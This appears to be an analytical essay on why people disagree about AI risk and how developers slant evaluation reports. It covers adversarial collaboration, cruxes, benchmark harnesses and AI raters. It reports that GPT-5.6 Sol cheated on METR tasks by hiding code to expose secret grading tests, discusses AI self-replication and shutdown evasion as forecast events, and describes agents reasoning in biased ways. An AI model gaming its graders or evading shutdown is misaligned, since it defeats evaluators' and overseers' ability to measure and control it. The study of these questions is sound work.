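Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about whether the experts or the superforecasters had the better estimate of extinction from AI. The experts gave survival a probability of 97%, and the superforecasters gave it 99.62%. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.03 in the superforecasters' favour, which would raise a 50% probability that they were right to less than 51%. Extinction from AI would favour the experts by a factor of almost eight, but nobody would be alive to revise their estimates. The Forecasting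 Research Institute has therefore asked sceptics and worried experts to look together for events by 2030 that would change their estimates.

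## Sceptics and worried experts examining AI risk together

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 22 people spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 trying to find out why they disagreed about the danger from AI. The Institute organised the work as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree about a study's outcome design and carry it out together.

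### Who took part and who moved

The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all taken part in the 2022 tournament, where they put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers familiar with the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%. The organisers found some of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The organisers looked for people who cooperated well, so the most defensive people on both sides probably stayed out. But the sceptics had already argued about AI for months in the tournament and stayed below 1%, so they were unlikely to change their minds easily.

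The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31. Sceptics received essays arguing for concern, and most of them attended question sessions with experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. Between calls they argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in if the discussion became hostile.

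The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The estimates changed as follows:

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
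| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, but the debate probably caused little of that. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, a change they could have learned about without the debate. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. The study had no comparison group that skipped the debate, so we can't tell how much the estimates would have changed anyway.

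Some critics of the 2022 tournament suspected that superforecasters hadn't absorbed the arguments for worry. That explanation is unlikely here, because when the organisers asked everyone at the end for each side's three best arguments, people described their opponents' case much as the opponents did. Sceptics could explain why an AI with almost any goal might try to acquire resources, and worried participants could explain why killing every human would be hard. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

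### Measuring whether a question could change a mind

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates of catastrophe. Most of these questions had to have an answer by 2030. A good crux needs an uncertain answer as well as a large effect, since an alarming event that nobody expects will probably not teach anyone anything. One can measure both together as the expected change in a person's estimate:

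expected change = P(C) × |P(U if C) − P(U)| + P(not C) × |P(U if not C) − P(U)|

Here U is the catastrophe, C is the event that the question asks about, and P is the person's probability.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. The expected size of the change is 0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3, or about 5.6 percentage points.

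Each half of that sum is 2.8 points. The halves must be equal because Alice's present estimate is the average of her two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities. If she expected to be more worried on average after hearing the answer, she should already be more worried.

The same rule limits how much sceptics can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. So a sceptic who says that almost nothing that happens by 2030 is likely to change their mind much may just be consistent.

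The study used a logarithmic version of the measure, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the risk and so matters much more than a rise from 15% to 18%. On that scale, Alice's question would give her about 2% of the information she would get from learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. That was typical of the best questions for the worried group.

### How much of the gap the questions explained

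The organisers and participants thought of about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of them and about an hour each on four. The question that would do most to bring the sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. These were the answers of a typical pair, under the false names that the study gave them:

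| Finding by the end of 2030 | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| No | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

This pair would move closer together only if the answer was "no". A "yes" would push them further apart, because both would become more worried, Yael much more than Blake. Blake gave "yes" a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. Combining these into a single forecast of about 22% gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the study's logarithmic scale, the question would remove 5.35% of their disagreement.

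The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake to a "yes", moving from 0.1% to 1%, but thought a "yes" had only a 1% chance. Agreement is also slow because, although a "yes" could come at any point before the deadline, a firm "no" isn't possible until the end of 2030.

Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median person on each side would not change their estimate if American economic growth averaged 4% a year, or if the government required tests of AI systems before release.

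Each side's most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of catastrophe, the median worried participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would probably take a trusted person's change of mind as a sign that important new evidence had appeared, though group loyalty could also explain the result. To check this, an experimenter could describe the new evidence to all participants but tell only half of them that the researchers had changed their minds. If being told this still had a large effect on people who had studied the evidence, deference would be the better explanation.

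People may not predict their own future opinions reliably. One question concerned two incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. When worried participants spent ten minutes on it, the median person expected such incidents to raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe to 37%. When they spent an hour on a version of it, the figure was 17%, lower than their estimate without the incidents. Worried participants also often said that particular new policies would barely affect their estimates, yet policymakers' attention was the main reason they gave for the changes they did make. The figure of about 5% is therefore a rough guide to how much the best crux would achieve.

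The sceptics and the worried participants made some similar long-term forecasts. In both groups, the median estimate was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically important fields. The median sceptic estimated a 30% chance, and the median worried participant a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

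### Stubbornness, different priors or weak evidence?

Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as a possible reason for the lack of convergence, but they did not test for it. Both sides had reputations to protect, yet the worried participants who changed their estimates all moved towards the sceptics. That suggests they were not simply defending their position. But people who fear extinction presumably also hope to be wrong, so here too motivated reasoning could push estimates in either direction.

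Different priors about how the world changes could produce the same result. The sceptics tended to assume that big changes are slow and that many things would have to go wrong before humanity died out. The worried participants started from the observation that a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as when humans spread and many large mammals disappeared, so they thought many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's proof that rational people with identical priors must agree once they all know each other's estimates and know that everyone is rational. The people in this study knew each other's estimates well and still disagreed, so they must have lacked the same priors, full rationality or trust in each other's reasoning, and many openly lacked that trust.

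The evidence may also have been too weak to move a careful reader. To go from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times more likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. A result with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the sceptic's estimate only to 0.36%, but it would raise a 20% estimate to 43%. Eight weeks of discussion produced many arguments but hardly any new observations of AI systems. If so, different priors created a gap that the evidence was too weak to close.

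Little's model implies that the estimates alone cannot separate these explanations from motive, but the participants' written predictions about their own reactions could help. Suppose METR reports the dangerous abilities, and sceptics who had said they would move to 1% move only to 0.2%. Suppose also that they move as far as they predicted when the news is reassuring, and that worried participants show the opposite pattern. Motivated resistance would explain that well. If participants instead fell equally short of their predictions after welcome and unwelcome news, they had probably just overestimated how much they would change their minds.

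A sceptic may have an honest reason for reacting less to a "yes" result than they predicted. They may have imagined something alarming, then seen a report in which the model barely passed. To rule this out, the organisers would need to account for how serious the finding was. Participants could say in advance how they would react to each grade of seriousness, and independent judges could then grade the finding.

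Forecasts on other subjects would help show how much priors contribute to the disagreement. If the sceptics also expect slower change than the worried participants in fields where neither side has a stake, such as the spread of a new surgical technique, the disagreement probably reflects different general views of the world. If the gap appears only for AI, motives or specific beliefs about AI are a more likely explanation. If the two sides disagree mainly because the evidence is weak, a dramatic and well-documented demonstration should move both substantially.

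For now, different priors and weak evidence are enough to explain the study's results. Motive may have influenced how people formed those priors years earlier, but an eight-week debate could not show whether it did.

### Where the arguments part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of such disagreements without bringing anyone together. They used AI language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview series, had said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each opinion into a chain of premises and labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. They also filled in premises that speakers had left unstated.

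On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They compared over 9,000 pairs of opposing arguments and looked for premises that contradicted each other. They then separated basic disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled another one first. For existential risk, the results were:

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of basic disagreements |
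|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The remaining disagreements are about definitions. Speakers mentioned facts most often but seldom disagreed about them. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree on what AI can do today. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks that good AI systems could contain the damage from bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and thinks that humanity would get no second chance.

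Koçak and colleagues do not explain why speakers argue as they do, or judge whether the arguments are sound. Their result shows where motivated reasoning would have the most influence, since a wish can sway a forecast more easily than a belief about a fact that anyone can look up. But honest differences in priors would appear in the same places. A person who wants to build AI might come to believe that it is controllable, and the analysis would classify the resulting disagreement as causal rather than as a conflict of interests or values.

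The method is also weak because podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts and speak partly to please an audience. Speakers often left their values unstated, so many of the values the models attributed to them were guesses. Still, the result agrees with the Institute's study, where people had weeks to bring up any hidden moral disagreement but mostly argued about how AI and society would behave.

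### An evening at Harvard

Arguments about AI risk can change some people's estimates. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads a research institute that warns about AI, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

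About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and the rest did not move. Familiarity with the subject made a large difference:

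| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so the experts' estimates did not hold steady merely because they were already near the top of the scale. The pattern is consistent with the idea that arguments persuade people who have not heard them before, which may be why eight weeks of debate did so little to change the minds of people who had. But newcomers also have no reputation that depends on their answer, so motivated reasoning could explain the pattern too. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare newcomers who have a stake, such as recent recruits to an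 AI developer's sales team, with well-read people who have none.

The audience was self-selected, drawn to a book with an alarming title. Its median estimate before the talk was around 50%, compared with 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. People may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and nobody surveyed a similar group that heard a different talk. The four short texts in Field's experiment had no clear effect on beliefs, so the setting or the audience may have mattered as much as the arguments.

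The audience also became more confident, and the least informed members gained the most confidence. Listening to one side's advocate for an hour, even with questioning, is a doubtful reason to become more confident. The experts moved slightly in the other direction, but that shift came from only two people and could easily be chance.

### Is adversarial collaboration a remedy?

The Institute's project took a lot of time for the agreement it produced. Participants would have spent about 1,200 hours on it if everyone had worked the median hours for their group, and the organisers also moderated about 35 calls. Other fields have had somewhat better results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars looking back on their own collaborations said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said that neither had, and 41% said it was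 complicated. Those who changed usually refined their theory rather than giving it up.

Scholars in such projects can often collect new data on the question they disagree about. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) reports two American studies, with 6,181 people in total, of whether political ideology affects how well people update their beliefs on evidence. The participants in the AI project could not run an equivalent experiment because their main question was about the year 2100.

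The method did show how much the two sides agreed on, and it left a written record of what each person said would change their mind. Anyone who later dismisses a result as unimportant will have to explain why they had called it important. The Danish politicians who changed their priorities after seeing school results never had to give such an explanation.

The project's weakest point was the choice of judges. One question asked whether, by 2030, most people who had thought carefully about the problem of keeping AI under control would agree on a theoretical solution. The worried team would choose the experts who decided the answer. A "yes" would cut the median worried participant's risk estimate from 25% to 2% and leave the median sceptic's unchanged. A question like that could bring the two sides closer only if they chose the judges together.

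Adversarial collaboration would probably work better on a smaller dispute, such as whether a particular model can copy itself to another computer. A sceptic and a worried expert could agree on the tools, the number of attempts and the standard for success, then run the test together. The result would not settle how likely extinction is, but neither expert could easily blame it on the other's methods.

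## Developers reporting test results on their own models

A developer that tests its own model usually decides alone which tools the model gets, how many attempts it has and what counts as success. Several different settings may be reasonable, and they can produce very different scores. If staff see the scores before deciding which one to publish, their commitment to the company can influence the choice even when every score is genuine.

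### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple two-dimensional games that players have to figure out without instructions. ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation, designed it to test how well AI handles unfamiliar problems. A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember.

In September 2026, the foundation tested OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, as described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses memory features built by the model's own developer. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra was set to do:

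| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, said the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". According to a footnote, OpenAI used its own harness, which changed two settings to match real-world use more closely. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman said "welcome to the AGI era" at a press briefing. ARC Prize published both scores and called the results a major milestone, but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

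Both harnesses have a sensible purpose. ARC Prize wants to compare models under identical conditions, and believes a future AGI should manage with the minimal harness. OpenAI wants to know what its model can do with the features customers use. The 99.9% result therefore fairly describes Astra with those features.

OpenAI's comparison with other models is harder to defend. Its results table put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, so its like-for-like lead was 55 points rather than 92. The table also listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, but The Next Web reports that Opus 5 cleared every level using a harness built by Nvidia.

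OpenAI had itself explained why such a comparison misleads. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026), published five weeks before Astra's launch, describes how the official harness threw away Sol's reasoning after every move and deleted its oldest moves when the record grew too long. When OpenAI's staff changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They recommended such settings for all comparisons between models. The 38.3% came from a different set of games, so OpenAI could not simply have put it in the September table, but it could have used Astra's 62.7%.

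The July post shows that OpenAI made its argument about harnesses before it saw ARC Prize's results for Astra. But its staff had started looking for a fault because Sol's low score puzzled them, and they said low scores on another public test had once led them to a similar discovery. People with a directional goal also check unwelcome results more closely, though in this case the check found a real problem. To tell whether the checking was one-sided, one would need to know how often OpenAI looks equally hard for settings that make its scores too high.

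### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one case it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests that would grade its work. METR's estimate depended on how it scored such attempts:

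| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A small example shows how the scoring rule can matter so much. Suppose a model tries ten very long tasks, solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the testers discard those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. At 40%, the model succeeds less than half the time, so its time horizon must be shorter than these tasks. At 57% or 70%, the horizon must be longer, and with few longer tasks to test, estimating how much longer is mostly guesswork.

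Each rule can be defended. An employer would not pay a programmer for a faked solution, so it makes sense to count one as a failure. Someone worried about sabotage might count it as a success, because a model that can break into the grading system has shown a dangerous skill. The choice of rule also affects how Sol ranks against its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that at 11.3 hours Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

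METR had a standard rule before it tested Sol, so it had less freedom to pick a convenient answer. It also published all three estimates and said none was a robust measurement. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, and could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says their review did not change the post's conclusions or tone.

### Measuring slant

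To check a developer's report for slant, researchers could list every defensible way of running and scoring the test, get the result from each, and calculate what share of the other results are less favourable to the developer than the published figure. Across many tests, this share should average about 50% if the developer chose its methods without regard to the outcome. People with no stake should write the list before anyone sees the scores, since bias can also affect which methods they consider defensible.

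OpenAI's 99.9% was the highest of ARC Prize's 12 results. Most of its advantage over the others comes from the harness, since picking the best effort level within one harness, the Provider Adapter, added only 1.6 points to the average. OpenAI disclosed that its scores "are the maximum at any effort". Readers can allow for a disclosed rule like this if the developer also applies it to rivals' models.

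Publishing the best of several runs raises a score even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model's true score is 60%, and individual runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of five runs will average 62.3%, and the best of ten 63.1%. The same happens on a leaderboard if a developer privately enters ten equally good versions of a model and keeps only the top score. A rival that enters one version with a true score of 61% will usually rank lower despite being better. If the versions differ in quality, private testing can also help the developer find the best one, but part of the winner's score will still be luck.

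Developers can also select results by testing one version of a model and releasing another. In 2025, Meta denied reports that it had published results from an internal version of its Llama 4 model instead of the public one. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026).

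Forlini also used archived copies of OpenAI's launch post to trace changes to five of the measures it reported. The last column below comes from a later version of the post:

| Measure and model | First version | Changed to | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Mathematics, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
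| Mathematics, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Coding, Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Exploiting recent software flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Health, Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Health, Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that developers can quickly re-run tests under different conditions to improve their marketing, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". OpenAI replied that most scores vary by a few points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on such tests at Snorkel AI, found late changes unsurprising because the model and its settings are often still changing in the last days before a launch.

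According to The Next Web, the pattern of changes mostly favours Astra, but the evidence for that is thin. The first changes to the hallucination, mathematics and coding figures made Astra look better, while those to the software flaws and health figures helped the models it was compared with. If each change were equally likely to favour either side, at least three of the five would favour Astra half the time. OpenAI also reversed the largest changes. Whether a change favours Astra can even depend on how the gap is calculated. When the hallucination rates fell, Astra went from making about a third as many errors as Sol to about a fifth, but its lead in percentage points shrank from 8.0 to 7.4.

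Independent tests of many models would be more informative. For each test, researchers could calculate:

slant = (developer's score for its own model − independent score) − (developer's score for a rival − independent score)

Suppose a developer reports 70% for its own model and 61% for a rival's, while an outside laboratory gets 64% and 60%. The developer's figure is 6 points higher than the laboratory's for its own model and 1 point higher for the rival's, so the slant is 5 points. If the developer's harness raised every model's score equally, both differences would grow by the same amount and the slant would not change. If several developers each showed a slant toward their own models, it would be hard to attribute the pattern to one company's unusual methods.

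Developers might still get better results from their own models because they know best how to run them, as may happen when psychologists test instruments they designed. Researchers could check this by giving the outside laboratory the developer's exact set-up. If the laboratory also got 70%, know-how would explain the gap, but if it got 64%, the developer had probably been lucky or selective.

Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores alone cannot show motive. OpenAI's staff may sincerely think their harness gives the fairer measure. They may have chosen the larger number as advertising without believing it was fairer, which would be a strategic statement, not motivated reasoning. Or their wish for Astra to succeed may have made the argument for their harness seem stronger than it was. The launch post would be the same in all three cases. ARC Prize also has a stake, since its reputation depends partly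 on having designed a test that is hard for AI.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

A developer can also have a stake in the test itself. Meyer (2025) reports in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that OpenAI's o3 model scored just over 25% in late 2024 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had scored under 2%. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI had paid for them.

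Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained in January 2025 that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see most of the solutions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the funding. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3's score. Even then, Epoch AI did not explain who owned the problems. It could have told the mathematicians earlier that an AI company was the sponsor, and it admitted that it should have done so more systematically.

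OpenAI had access to the solutions but may not have used them. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the material. In remarks quoted by The Decoder, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that he believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before running its own test on problems withheld from OpenAI.

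Epoch AI planned to hold back the solutions to 50 problems as a check. If a model did much worse on these than on equally hard problems whose solutions OpenAI had seen, that would suggest an unfair advantage. With only 50 problems, a score of 25% has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the comparison could reveal a large advantage but not a small one. OpenAI would also receive the questions for the held-back problems and could in principle work out the answers.

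Epoch AI also promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It now publishes a list of its funders. The withheld solutions are more useful than disclosure because they let someone check the score.

### How much of its research does Claude lead?

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models carry out. It used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, the AI "leads", which means that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

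The same records could be summarized by saying that AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, that it led 26%, or that it did none of it fully autonomously. The share also depends on whether tasks or hours are counted. If an AI leads five one-hour tasks and people lead five nine-hour tasks, the AI leads half of the tasks but only a tenth of the working time. Anthropic could benefit from either a high or a low figure. A high one advertises Claude's ability and supports the company's calls for caution, while a low one might reassure governments and customers.

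Critics read such evidence differently. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, looked at OpenAI models' scores on real research tasks and concluded that progress there had been flat. Scores on a fixed set of tasks can stay flat while a company's staff hand more work to a tool, because they may do so as they get used to it, even if it has improved little. In *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, a response to an Anthropic post about AI that improves itself, Marcus wrote that the company had shown "just faster coding" under human control.

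Leading a task is also different from saving time on it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates, with low confidence, that AI had sped up work at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.55, and suggests that well-informed employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. Employees' impressions are a weak check on these figures, since the programmers in METR's trial were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

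### Can an AI do the rating?

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work records for its index. A model's expectations can affect how it handles evidence, even though it lacks the financial and career interests that could bias an employee.

Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, tested this with four AI agents, models that can write and run their own analyses. In 1,800 runs of the main experiment, agents received invented data on medicine, elections or military conflict. The numbers stayed the same while the labels changed. In the medical task, agents had to decide whether an exposure, labelled as alcohol, a COVID-19 vaccine or just "exposure X", caused throat cancer. Yang had already found that all four agents considered alcohol a much more likely cause than the vaccine.

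The correct analysis ignored medical visits and medication that came after the exposure. In one version of the data the exposure was harmful, and adjusting for these later events hid much of the harm. In another version it was harmless, and the same adjustment made it look dangerous. The agents based their final answer on this mistaken adjustment in the following share of runs:

| Agent | Harmful: alcohol | Harmful: vaccine | Harmless: alcohol | Harmless: vaccine |
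|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If an agent honestly believes that medical visits mean something different for drinkers than for vaccinated people, it should treat the two labels differently in the same way whether the mistake hides harm or creates it. Gemini and GLM instead made the mistake more often for the vaccine when it hid harm and more often for alcohol when it created harm. Claude Opus 4.8 showed a large difference only when the exposure was harmful. It also ran about four times as many further commands after finding the correct result for the vaccine as for alcohol, which resembles how a person keeps checking an unwelcome answer.

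Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, by which he means selecting evidence to protect an existing belief. Kahan would probably call it confirmation bias, because nobody gave the agents a stake in the answer. Clearer instructions only partly fixed the problem in GLM. When Yang specified which effect to estimate and pointed out that the visits and medication came after the exposure, GLM found the vaccine harmful in 46% of runs, up from 12%, compared with 100% for alcohol.

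Sol did best in this experiment, although it cheated more than other models in METR's experiment. An agent can therefore apply a consistent rule to data and still be untrustworthy when its own score is at stake.

Yang's results show that using an AI rater may replace an employee's wishes with a model's expectations, which are harder to see. Anthropic's staff also had to choose the model, the instructions and the records, so their wishes could still have affected the result. The results don't show that Claude favours Anthropic, since Yang did not test loyalty to a developer.

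One advantage of an AI rater is that researchers can give it the same record thousands of times without it remembering the previous times. They could change only the name of the AI credited with the work, from Claude to a rival's model, and see whether each model rated work higher under its own name. People who did not know which company the records came from could then rate a sample, to check whether all the models overrate AI's contribution.

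### Admissions that cost something

Developers sometimes publish results that make them look worse. OpenAI's table for Astra showed Claude Fable 5.1 ahead by 65.7 to 61.2 on a general intelligence index and by 65.0% to 57.2% on a difficult exam. OpenAI also acknowledged in the post that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, when work helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work in its disclosures on computing power, which made its safety share look smaller.

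An admission is stronger evidence of candour when the developer had more to gain by staying silent. Artificial Analysis publishes the intelligence index, so OpenAI could not have hidden Astra's score. If 90% of candid developers and 60% of developers who slant their reports would publish such a score, publishing it favours candour by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. For a damaging result that only the developer knows, the figures might be 50% and 10%, a ratio of 5. The finding about Astra's reasoning is closer to the second case, though a developer might also admit one weakness to make its other claims more believable.

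OpenAI has also withdrawn its support for SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, and did not include it in Astra's launch results. The company would have lost a selling point if its models led on the test, but if they were behind, or if all the leading models had similar scores, it would have lost little and might even have gained. The decision could have been right in either case, because a flawed test should be dropped regardless of which model scores highest. But it is strong evidence of candour only if OpenAI was ahead on the test when it found the flaws.

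### Critics who change the standard

People who doubt that AI is advancing quickly can also slant evidence. Some have cited low scores on ARC Prize's earlier tests as a sign that AGI is far away. Astra now scores 98.5% on the first test and 95.0% on the second. A critic who responds that such puzzles never mattered is doing what the Danish politicians did when they changed their priorities after seeing school results.

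Critics can consistently say that a high score does not prove AGI, since passing a test may be necessary for AGI without being sufficient. But if a low score would have lowered their estimate of the chance of AGI, a high score must raise it. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI within five years, and that AI has an 80% chance of mastering a certain test this year if AGI is that close and a 30% chance if it is not. A failure should lower the sceptic's estimate to about 3%, and a success should raise it to about 23%. A sceptic who would have lowered the estimate after a failure but refuses to raise it after a success is interpreting the evidence in a biased way.

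ARC Prize does fairly well by this standard. It says it warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that mastering the test would not prove AGI, so it did not invent that objection for Astra. It had also predicted that AI would keep needing more moves than people, and it reported that this prediction had failed. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of levels. After Astra's launch, the foundation agreed to report results from both harnesses, which gives developers' preferred conditions more prominence than before.

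Its plan to build harder tests is more ambiguous. Continually adding tests that AI can't yet pass is useful for research, but it also means there will always be a new reason to say that AI falls short. Marcus's claim that AGI will need "new ideas" has a similar weakness unless he says beforehand what result would show that a system had them.

Researchers could measure slant among critics much as they would among developers. They could collect the tests each critic once treated as important and record which ones the critic later dismissed and whether AI had passed them by then. Suppose a critic dismissed eight of the ten tests that AI had passed but only one of the ten it still failed. AI's success might have exposed real flaws in the tests it passed, such as answers that had leaked into the training data. Independent judges would therefore need to decide whether the tests AI still failed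 had similar flaws. If those tests did, the critic had looked for flaws mainly where the result was unwelcome, as OpenAI's staff may have done when Sol scored 7.8%.

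## Developers arguing that their own models are safe

Even when a test score is accurate, someone has to argue from it to a decision about whether to release the model, and that person usually works for the developer. The argument can be presented as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) notes that international standards recommend safety cases for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste. AI developers and regulators are now considering them for advanced models.

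### Claims, arguments and evidence

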